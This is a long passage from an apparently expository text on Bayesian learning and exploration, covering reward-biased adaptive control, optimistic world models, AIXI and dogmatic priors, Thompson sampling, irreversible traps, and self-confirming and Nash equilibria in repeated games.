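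Averaging over models, instead of choosing one, sometimes helps. Suppose Campi's controller considers only the true model and the pair (1, 1), and chooses $k$ to minimize the expected long-run cost under its posterior. It never becomes certain of the false model, so it always picks a $k$ slightly below 5/8. The two models then make slightly different predictions, and the data eventually identify the true one. Averaging doesn't help the diner, because one action is best over a whole range of beliefs and taking it gives no information about the other action.

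### Infinitely many possible systems

With a continuum of models, the argument for finite classes fails because some false model nearly always fits the record better than the true one, and the largest margin can grow without limit. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, solved this problem for linear systems with quadratic costs, of which the furnace equation is the simplest case. They treated the true system as drawn from a prior, which let them prove that the least-squares estimate converges and that its limit is correct in every direction in which evidence keeps growing. As in Doob's theorem, the proof does not cover a set of true systems with zero volume.

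Their weight grows more slowly than $\log t$. They prove that the average cost is the lowest possible, and that the number of periods in which the controller's policy is clearly wrong grows no faster than the weight. They suspect that the limit of $\log t$ is much stricter than necessary, since they need it mainly to prove that the system stays stable.

Campi's own version of the idea, "bet on the best", needs no explicit bonus. The controller keeps a set of models that the data have not refuted and acts on the one with the lowest optimal cost. If the actual cost is higher than that, the data refute the model and the controller moves on to the next. Otherwise, because the true model is still in the set, the controller's cost is no higher than the true system's optimal cost. The test must therefore reject a model when the actual cost exceeds the cost it predicted, without rejecting the true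 model.

The main alternative to the cost bias is to add small random probing signals to the control, much as a seller can keep varying the price. Bittanti and Campi (2006), in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, name these as the two known remedies.

### How much reward the method loses

Kumar and Becker proved that the average reward reaches the optimum, but this result allows total regret to grow at any rate slower than $t$. Starting in 2020, researchers revived the method and proved much tighter bounds.

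Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* that regret in bandit problems grows like $\log T$ over $T$ periods, the best possible rate, if the weight is $C\log t$ and $C$ is large enough. The diner's case shows why $C$ matters. If the Bell is good, the chance that the false model ever leads by $L$ nats is at most $e^{-L}$, by the martingale inequality used earlier. The false model keeps her away on evening $t$ only if its lead is at least $0.3\,C\log t$, which has probability at most $t^{-0.3C}$. With $C=4$, these bounds add up to less than 6, so on average she stays away on fewer than 6 evenings over her whole life. With $C=1$, their sum grows like $T^{0.7}$, so the argument no longer gives a logarithmic bound.

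The required $C$ thus depends on the gap between the best option and the next best, which a learner usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues show that for normally distributed rewards it can estimate the gap as it goes and still achieve the logarithmic rate. With a known gap, their rule for such rewards is very simple: take the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward}+\frac{\alpha(t)}{2N},$$

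where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried that option. An option that the learner neglects keeps the same average and the same $N$ while $\alpha(t)$ grows, so the learner always comes back to it.

For bandits whose rewards depend linearly on measured features, Hung and colleagues use a weight of $\sqrt t$ and obtain regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$. For controlled Markov chains with finitely many states, Mete and colleagues prove regret of order $\log T$. Their controller must know which transitions are impossible and a lower bound on the probability of the others, and the weight again depends on the gap. The constant in their bound contains the fifth power of the number of states, so the bound is of little use for predicting the early performance of a large system.

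For linear systems, Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, keep the bonus but let the controller choose only models within a region around the best-fitting one that very probably contains the true model. Regret then grows like $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The version without this constraint did equally well in their simulations, but they don't prove a rate for it. In tests that included the flight control of a Boeing 747, both versions did far better than Thompson sampling and than a method that uses the constraint without the bonus, mainly because those two had trouble keeping the system stable. Both versions did only marginally better than adding noise to the control, although the noise method needs a stabilizing controller to start from.

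### The bonus in deep reinforcement learning

Some artificial agents train a neural network, called a *world model*, to predict the effects of their actions, and then improve their policy on experience it simulates. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that this is certainty equivalence again, with the same risk of settling on a poor policy. They added a term to the world model's training that gently pushes its predictions towards high-reward outcomes, and a second term that keeps those predictions varied.

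They tested the change on two existing agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, in 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the change raised DreamerV3's average from 97% to 153% and STORM's from 76% to 81%. Krull and Up N Down account for about 54 of the roughly 55 points DreamerV3 gained. In Krull, the average score doubled while the median run got worse, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain. In Up N Down, the median more than tripled. DreamerV3 improved in 14 games and did worse in 11.

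The bonus should help most where rewards are rare, because an agent that has found no reward has little reason to look further. The results partly support this. In a simulated task that rewards the agent only when it swings a two-jointed pendulum upright, DreamerV3's average score rose from 8 to 35. In the Atari game Private Eye, it rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median run stayed at 100.

The theory of the fading bonus doesn't cover these agents, because Mete and colleagues keep the weight constant relative to the *average* log-likelihood per observation. This is the same as a weight that grows in proportion to $t$ relative to the total log-likelihood, which in the diner's case led to a fixed share of wasted evenings. Mete and colleagues chose a very small constant, 0.0001, and found that 0.1 badly damaged learning. They suggest that a weight that adapts to the agent's experience could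 work better.

Developers can use the same device when they train language models on human preferences. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that estimates a reward function from people's choices between pairs of answers and adds a bias based on the highest value attainable under that function. The bias favours high values while developers can still collect new comparisons. When they have only a fixed set, they reverse the sign of the bias, because they won't gather new data that could reveal an overrated answer.

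## A universal agent with a prior over all computable environments

The controllers in the previous section could get stuck even when the true system was among their models. A stronger prior made this rarer but could not rule it out. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealized agent with a far wider prior. It gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program can simulate, so its prior has full support and is correctly specified if the true environment is computable.

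### The agent

In each period, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* is a model in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the diner's models, each restaurant's probabilities stayed the same from evening to evening, but in an environment the effect of an action can change on a set date or in response to something the agent did long ago. A policy therefore gives an action for every possible history. The agent can never reset the environment to an earlier point to see what another action would have done.

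Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, combines the environments into a mixture,

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t),$$

where the $a$'s are actions, the $e$'s are what the agent receives, and $w(\nu)$ is the prior probability of environment $\nu$. For AIXI, $w(\nu)$ is roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer. Simple environments thus start with more probability than complicated ones, an idea that comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

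With discount factor $\delta$, the *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\delta^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,h\right],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ periods from now. The factor $1-\delta$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 1/2 in every period has value 1/2. AIXI is a patient learner that follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture $\xi$. No program can compute its choices exactly, and researchers study it as an ideal.

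There are countably many programs, so the true environment has positive prior probability and the general guarantee applies. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, the total expected forecast error is at most 693 nats, and the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000. Switching to another universal computer changes program lengths, and therefore this bound, by at most a constant.

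Hutter concedes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his own presentation of AIXI, that no agent that acts can have a similar bound on its losses. An example that Leike takes from Hutter shows why. An agent must press one of two buttons. In one environment, the left button brings a reward of 1 forever and the right button 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses, it forfeits all future reward in one of the two environments.

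### What AIXI learns about its own policy

AIXI does learn what its own policy is worth. Write $\nu^*$ for the true environment. Leike proves that for every policy $\pi$,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_{\nu^*}^\pi(h)\to 0$$

with probability one, along the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\nu^*$. This is *on-policy value convergence*: the value that the agent expects from its policy approaches the value that the policy really has.

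This follows from strong merging, which holds because the prior gives the truth positive probability. The error in the value is at most the total variation distance between forecast and truth over the whole future, just as the error in a single period's expected utility is at most the distance for that period.

An agent can forecast the next reward perfectly and still be wrong about a change due in a thousand periods, so correct forecasts of the next reward would not be enough by themselves. How much this matters depends on the *effective horizon*, the number of periods after which only a given small share of the discount weight remains. With $\delta=0.99$, 99% of the weight falls within the next 459 periods. If the effective horizon stays bounded, weak merging is enough for the theorem. Under some other ways of discounting, the horizon grows as the agent ages, and the proof needs strong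 merging.

The forecast and the truth in this argument both describe the future under $\pi$, so the theorem, like the guarantee for played actions, covers only the policy the agent is following. It gives no information about the value of any other policy.

### A choice that no data can inform

Suppose an agent can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 in every period. Leaving fixes the reward from that period on, at 1 in a good environment and 0 in a bad one. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the bad environment.

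Staying forever has value 1/2, and leaving has value $(1-p)\times1+p\times0=1-p$. The agent therefore stays if $p$ is above 1/2. While it stays, both environments give a reward of 1/2, so Bayes' rule never changes $p$. If $p$ starts at 0.6 and the environment is good, the agent stays forever and earns half of what it could by leaving. On-policy value convergence still holds, because the agent expects 1/2 and receives 1/2.

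The diner abandoned the better restaurant only after a bad meal, but this agent can miss the better option without any bad luck. Making the agent more patient doesn't help either, because the discount factor does not appear in the comparison. A patient diner can risk another evening at the Bell because a bad meal would spoil only that evening, whereas this agent's first experiment determines its whole future.

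### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extend this kind of trap to priors over all computable environments. They prove that for any computable policy $\pi$, any mixture $\xi$ over all the environments, and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another prior that also gives every environment positive probability. Under this new prior, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one after any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ and $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$. They call this a *dogmatic prior* because it can make AIXI conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

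In Leike's version of the construction, every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Since $\pi$ is computable, the twins are too, so they already belong to the class. The dogmatic prior moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's probability to its twin and leaves the rest in place.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees, so the data cannot change their relative probabilities. After a departure, the twins give no reward and the original environments give at most 1, so departing is worth at most $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, so the agent departs only if this value is at most $\varepsilon$.

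With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI sticks to any chosen policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum. The same prior would hardly harm a learner that only forecasts. Each environment keeps at least a hundredth of its former probability, so the bound on the total forecast error rises by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a very poor policy. Leike and Hutter describe a game in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any option with a positive expected reward.

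One answer is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike agrees that the universal computers behind these priors are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal computers simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to require that short programs translate between the chosen computer and a standard one. Someone must then choose the standard, and a dogmatic computer can still be close to it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, running the standard computer's programs on the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits.

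The dogmatic prior also undermines earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior, and for some priors a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

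Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. This is because, for any two different policies, some environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second forever after their actions first differ.

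### A failure that no prior avoids

*Asymptotic optimality* is a more demanding standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the value of its policy and that of the best policy for that environment goes to zero over time, with both values measured from the current history onward. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI meets this standard with probability one.

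Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. His result holds for every prior that gives all computable environments positive probability, not just contrived ones. The proof, as Leike presents it, starts from an environment in which the agent can either stay, for a reward of 1/2, or go on an excursion, which gives no reward. An excursion that begins in period $t$ lasts so long that at most $1/t$ of the discount weight remains when it ends.

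Suppose AIXI went on excursions forever. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, which goes to zero, so by on-policy convergence the value AIXI expects would also go to zero. But this environment has some prior probability $w > 0$, and because it is deterministic, its correct predictions never lower its posterior probability. Staying forever is worth 1/2 in this environment, so AIXI always expects at least $w/2$ from the best policy. This is a contradiction, so AIXI makes only finitely many excursions.

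Suppose a second environment is identical until some time after that last excursion, but from then on leaving always gives a reward of 1. AIXI sees the same history and keeps staying, so it gets a reward of 1/2 when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent eventually decides that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward.

The problem is harder than the diner's when the environment can change. She could find out how good the Bell was by visiting enough times, but in a changing environment no finite amount of exploration can show that a bad option will stay bad. An agent must explore infinitely often, for a whole effective horizon each time, to be asymptotically optimal in general environments.

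### Environments in which AIXI does learn to act well

Hutter responds by narrowing the class of environments. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class. Some classes have no such policy, including the class of all computable environments, as the two-button example shows. Hutter proves that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, then the policy that maximizes value under the mixture is also self-optimizing. He needs no other assumption about the structure of the class.

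The proof compares the agent with a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$, where $\pi_t$ is one that the agent could switch to in period $t$. Let $\Delta_\nu(\pi)$ be the shortfall of $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ compared with the best policy there, starting from the current history, and let $w_t(\nu)$ be the posterior probability of $\nu$. If $\pi_\xi$ is the agent's policy, then

$$w_t(\nu^*)\,\Delta_{\nu^*}(\pi_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_t(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(\pi_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_t(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(\pi_t).$$

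The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative. The second holds because the agent's policy has the highest average value, and so the smallest average shortfall. If the shortfalls of $\pi_t$ go to zero in every environment, the right-hand side goes to zero. Since the posterior probability of the true environment does not go to zero, the agent's own shortfall must go to zero.

Leike points out that readers have often misunderstood which histories the theorem covers. The policies $\pi_t$ must do well after the histories that actually occur. An agent acting alone generates these histories itself, but they may also come from another policy. If that policy has explored enough, a Bayesian agent that continues from the resulting history will act well.

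The main example is the class of *ergodic* controlled Markov chains with finitely many states, in which the system keeps returning to every state whatever the agent does. In this class, $\pi_t$ can ignore the record, explore everything from scratch and then exploit what it finds. If the exploration takes 1,000 periods, an agent that gives equal weight to the next million periods loses at most 0.1% of its value by exploring, while an agent with $\delta=0.99$ would lose almost all of it. The theorem therefore applies to this class only if the effective horizon grows without limit. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent, just as a diner with a fixed discount factor can abandon the better restaurant.

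### Thompson sampling

Another reply is to keep the large class and change how the agent chooses. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options of unknown quality, lets the agent act on a model drawn at random from its posterior. Leike's version for general environments repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

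The share of discount weight that the horizon may leave out shrinks towards zero over time.

The agent must follow each draw for a whole horizon because some rewards come only after a long effort. Suppose a reward comes only after ten steps without reward, and the agent gives probability 0.01 to the environments that contain it. If the agent drew again at every step and turned back whenever it drew an environment without the reward, it would complete an attempt with probability $0.01^{10}$, compared with 0.01 if it drew once and followed that draw for all ten steps.

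Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in a countable class. The proof requires the class to contain the true environment, but it doesn't require a special prior or way of discounting. The agent can still make large mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become increasingly improbable.

The argument for why this works divides the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. If the best policy for the drawn environment is also nearly best for the true one, the agent does well. If the drawn environment offers more reward than the true one can deliver, the agent receives less than it expected and learns from the shortfall. If the drawn environment offers too little, the agent may learn nothing, which is how a greedy learner gets stuck. But the agent also keeps drawing from the first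 group, and the rewards it then receives are evidence against the environments in the third. Leike presents this argument only as an intuition, and the proof for stochastic environments uses a different method.

Thompson sampling can explore far more than is worthwhile. In an example based on Leike's, one option always gives a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 periods, an agent that always takes the first option gets a total of 1 less than an agent that always takes the best. A Thompson sampler that draws a new hypothesis from its posterior each period tries about 500 options on average before it finds the best one, so it gets about 500 less.

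Leike also relates asymptotic optimality to regret, here the total undiscounted reward that the agent misses. Regret that grows more slowly than time is impossible in general, because an agent that presses the wrong button loses 1 in every later period. An environment is *recoverable* if the expected difference between the value of having followed the best policy from the start and the value of switching to it in period $t$, after following any other policy, goes to zero as $t$ grows. In a recoverable environment, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon also grows more slowly than time.

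Geometric discounting meets the conditions on discounting but makes recoverability hard to satisfy, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and a detour of fixed length always takes up the same share of it. Leike suggests weights proportional to $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The horizon that contains 99% of the remaining weight is then about 940 periods in period 10,000 and about 9,200 in period 1,000,000. It grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the time elapsed. With these weights, any system with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can get from every state to every other.

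### Agents that predict their own behaviour

AIXI finds its policy by searching through all possible futures. Two later universal agents instead learn to predict the consequences of their own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has a second mixture, over policies, and updates it on its own actions. In each period, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming it will then behave as this second mixture predicts. As the mixture learns to predict each small improvement in the agent's behaviour, the next choice builds on that improvement.

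Catt and colleagues prove that, under the mixture over environments, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's goes to zero if the mixture over policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits how much larger the gap can be after actions the agent does not normally take, about which on-policy convergence gives no information. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average gap one step after the worst such action must be less than about 1% larger than on the agent's usual path. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition in all but exotic cases, but they have not proved it.

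If the conjecture is true, Self-AIXI's value would approach that of AIXI under the same prior, but a dogmatic prior would still mislead both. Catt and colleagues also prove a self-optimizing theorem for their agent, but they have not yet found an interesting class in which all the theorem's assumptions hold. In experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed one of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

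Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions in the earlier proof unjustified and avoid them by adding random exploration. If Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability, its shortfall eventually stays below a limit that depends on that probability. This works because the agent keeps taking every short sequence of actions, so on-policy convergence also covers the alternatives it would otherwise abandon.

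Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, forecasts rewards without modeling the environment. For each action, it predicts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of periods, using a mixture of predictors that it updates by Bayes' rule. It takes the action with the highest forecast, except when it explores at random. Each total becomes known only after those periods have passed, so the agent rotates among several predictors and uses each one again only after the result of its last forecast is known.

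For any $\varepsilon>0$, some choice of AIQI's settings ensures that, with probability one, its shortfall eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ in every environment in the class. With $\delta=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, AIQI can achieve this by exploring once in 10,000 periods and forecasting rewards over 917 periods, rounded to 10,000 levels. The theorem also assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture includes the true distribution of the agent's own future rewards. That distribution depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device also used to study several such agents together.

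Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimizing when it learns from a history generated by another policy. It learns the value each action had when the other policy chose the later actions, which may differ from the action's value under AIQI's own policy.

### When exploration is irreversible

All these ways of forcing exploration can be disastrous when the agent must choose between staying and leaving. Suppose the agent gives the bad environment probability 0.99. A Thompson sampler draws the good environment one time in a hundred on average, and leaves when it does. AIQI, with the settings above, leaves by chance after about 20,000 periods on average, if it has not already left by choice. A controller with a fading bonus would also leave eventually. If the environment is bad, each of them earns nothing from then on.

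An agent that falls into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. Once it is in the trap, every action is equally bad, so its shortfall from the best available policy is zero. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent even has to try every trap, since any of them might contain a hidden reward. Leike concludes that an agent in such environments either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord.

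Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013. It usually acts like AIXI, but it spends a whole effective horizon seeking as much information as possible whenever it could still gain enough. If the horizon grows more slowly than time, its average shortfall goes to zero with probability one. To achieve this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Catt and colleagues report a later theorem that agents whose shortfall goes to zero with probability one, even if only on average over time, are certain to die.

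The agent believes that staying has value 0.5 and leaving has value 0.01. If those beliefs rest on good evidence about similar choices, AIXI is right to stay and the exploring agents are reckless. But if they come from a dogmatic prior, AIXI needlessly gives up half its possible reward. The agent's experience is the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on whether the prior deserves trust. Reports from someone who had already left could help, as the neighbour's reports would have helped the diner.

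## Players who learn about each other in a repeated game

When a learner's environment includes other learners, it has to forecast their responses. Suppose a firm decides every year whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, monopolizes. Staying out earns the firm 0. If it enters, it gains 1 if the incumbent shares the market and loses 1 if the incumbent starts a price war. A price war would cost the incumbent more than sharing, so the incumbent would share. But the firm gives a price war probability 0.6, expects to lose 0.2 by entering, and stays out. It learns nothing that year about how the incumbent would respond to entry, so its belief stays at 0.6 and it stays out the next year too.

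In game theory, a *strategy* states what a player would do at every point where it might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies. The firm and the incumbent are not in a Nash equilibrium, because the incumbent would share and the firm's best reply to that is to enter.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

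*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker standard that the firm does meet. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct at every point that play reaches. Beliefs about other points can be wrong, and repeating the equilibrium never contradicts them. Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium, as Formenti (2026) notes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

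The diner who has settled at the Anchor is in a one-player self-confirming equilibrium. Her beliefs were bound to settle because each restaurant's quality is fixed. In a game, however, opponents who are also learning keep changing what a player observes. Battigalli and Lanzani point out that beliefs and actions in a game may never settle, but if they do, they still settle at a self-confirming equilibrium.

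Someone who sees only what happens may be unable to tell a self-confirming equilibrium from a Nash equilibrium. The market would look the same if the incumbent really would fight. Staying out would then be the firm's best reply, and the threat would cost the incumbent nothing because nobody would enter.

The outcomes can differ when many firms face many such incumbents and hold different beliefs. Firms that expect sharing enter and find that they were right, while firms that expect a price war stay out and never learn that they were wrong. No Nash equilibrium produces this mixture of entering and staying out, because firms with correct beliefs would all enter.

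With three players, the outcomes can differ even if everyone in the same role holds the same belief. Suppose two partners, Ana and Ben, each earn 1 a year from a shop. Either can ask a judge to award the whole shop to one of them, which gives the winner 3 and the loser 0. The judge does not care who wins and does not find out who asked. Each partner is content to share if they think their own chance of winning is at most 1/3. If each expects the judge to favour the other, they share forever, so the judge never rules.

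This outcome is impossible in a Nash equilibrium. Both partners would need correct beliefs about the same judge, so their chances of winning would add up to 1. At least one would therefore have a chance of 1/2 or more and would go to court. If the judge knew which partner had gone to court, he could rule against that partner, and sharing would then be a Nash outcome.

Levine and Fudenberg looked for general conditions under which self-confirming and Nash outcomes are the same. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems and proves a replacement that puts a stricter requirement on beliefs. Self-confirming equilibria meet this requirement in games with "observed deviators", where players can tell who has departed from expected play.

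### How much patient players find out

The firm that stays out is myopic. Suppose a single entry would show it how the incumbent always responds. The firm would lose 0.2 on average in the year it enters, and with probability 0.4 it would then gain 1 in every later year. Entering is worthwhile if the firm's discount factor is above 1/3.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, analyse such experiments in a large population. In each period, randomly matched players play a game, and each updates a Bayesian prior about how others play. They see the actions in their own matches but not what their opponents would have done at points that play didn't reach. Players live for a finite number of periods and newcomers replace them, so some players are always still learning, even when the overall distribution of play is constant. If lives are long and players are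 very patient, this distribution is close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

Patient players therefore learn enough to correct any mistake about what would happen if they alone changed their action. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), by the same two economists, shows that players can remain mistaken about points two steps away from normal play. The paper first lets players' lifetimes go to infinity and then lets the discount factor approach 1. Every player's prior has full support, with a density that is positive throughout the interior of the set of possible strategies.

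In one of their examples, three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass.

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 stops | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Player 3 would pass. Player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would stop, so she would stop first. Player 1 correctly expects this and stops at once, so he gets 1 and the others get nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, and for some priors with full support it is stable even among very patient players. Player 2 could discover her mistake by passing once, but she gets to move only when some player 1 is experimenting.

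A player's patience matters less than how often such a chance comes. The economists' main example is a law from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, his accuser was put to death. In their simplified version, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and an accuser then names either the culprit or an innocent person.

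Suppose the river drowns half of the people thrown into it, guilty or not. A crime gives the suspect a payoff of 1, a false accusation gives the accuser 1, and punishment lowers either one's payoff by 10. If accusers tell the truth, a crime yields 1 − 5 = −4 on average, so suspects are better off obeying the law. Accusers believe that the river never drowns the innocent. They expect −9 from a false accusation and −5 from a true one, so they tell the truth. A false accusation would actually give them −4 on average.

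Suppose an accuser gives probability 0.1 to the river ignoring guilt. Lying once lowers his expected payoff by 3.5, and what he learns is worth at most 0.1 per later accusation. With a discount factor of 0.99, his later accusations together count as 99 present ones if he makes one every period, so what he learns could outweigh the loss. If he makes one every hundred periods on average, they count as about one, and he never lies.

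A more patient accuser would put more weight on later accusations. But for any fixed discount factor, the share of their lives that suspects spend experimenting with crime goes to zero as lives get longer, so accusers wait longer and longer between cases. The superstition can therefore survive among very patient players.

The belief that lightning strikes criminals would deter crime just as well and would need no judges or witnesses, but it would not last. Every suspect can choose to commit a crime in any period, so patient young suspects would commit a few crimes and find that lightning strikes criminals and others equally often.

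The entry game lasts at most two moves and the incumbent moves last, so it knows without experimenting that sharing pays better than fighting. In simple games like this one, with no chance moves and no ties in payoffs, patient learning always leads to the outcome in which every player would choose their best move at any point in the game. In the entry game, that means the firm enters and the incumbent shares.

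### When the same players meet forever

In these populations, players meet strangers and treat the distribution of play as fixed. When the same players meet in every period, each may react to everything the others have done. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in such a game eventually behave approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The main condition is that each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

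The first half of the proof extends the guarantee for a single learner. A model can now consist of a complete strategy for each opponent, giving the probabilities of their next actions after any history. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their forecasts merge strongly with the truth, even if the opponents' behaviour changes from period to period.

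*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever.

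Suppose each player gives probability 0.1 to the other never defecting first, and probability 0.45 to the other first defecting in period 1, 0.225 in period 2, and so on, halving each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating until the other defects is worth 3.20 in total, compared with 2.91 for defecting at once. The advantage grows as cooperation continues, so neither player ever defects. Each had given the other's actual strategy probability 0.1, which is the grain of truth. Each player's probability that the other will cooperate in the next period rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.996 after ten periods of cooperation.

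If each player had instead assigned only probability 0.01 to the other never defecting first, and scaled up the other probabilities, defecting at once would be better. Both would then defect from the start, and each would have assigned a probability of nearly one half to the other doing so. This prior and the original one both have a grain of truth and lead to a Nash equilibrium, but mutual cooperation earns three times as much as mutual defection. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

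### Why mistakes about unreached moves do not block the theorem

Merging makes forecasts correct only along the course that play takes. The second half of the proof handles the players' remaining mistakes by constructing new strategies. These prescribe what the players really do as long as nobody departs from the expected course of play. If one player departs, the others respond as that player had believed they would.

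If the others used these new strategies, each player would be right about what would happen if it deviated, so its behaviour would be approximately optimal. The new strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium that produces almost the same play as the real ones. The players may still be wrong about how the others would really respond to a deviation, so the theorem covers only behaviour. Play need not be close to any exact equilibrium.

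Three assumptions make this construction possible:

- **Perfect observation.** Everyone sees every action, so the others know who departed and whose belief to act out. Ana and Ben's judge does not, and no single ruling could match both of their beliefs.
- **Knowledge of one's own payoffs.** New strategies can make a false belief about an opponent come true, but they cannot change payoffs. The diner's mistake concerns how good the Bell is, so no opponent's strategy could make it correct.
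- **Independent strategies.** Each player believes that the others choose independently of one another. If a player believed that two opponents would secretly coordinate after its departure, separate strategies for those two could not reproduce that belief.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

A prior that spreads its probability widely may still give the true strategy probability zero. *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley, 1993) gives an example in which a player correctly believes that her opponent follows a fixed list of actions, A or B for each period. Her prior treats the list as if independent tosses of a fair coin had produced it. She learns the list one entry at a time, and her posterior converges to the true list. But under her prior, the entries she has seen don't help her predict the next one, so she always gives A probability 1/2 in the next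 period. Her prior has no grain of truth because it gives every particular infinite list probability zero.

Blume and Easley also show that Bayesian updating implies little about play unless the prior is restricted. Suppose the players act independently of one another and of the past, and each always chooses an action that would be best under some belief. Then there are priors under which they are all Bayesians maximizing expected utility, so almost any play is possible. Blume and Easley doubt that players will generally have priors that lead to Nash behaviour.

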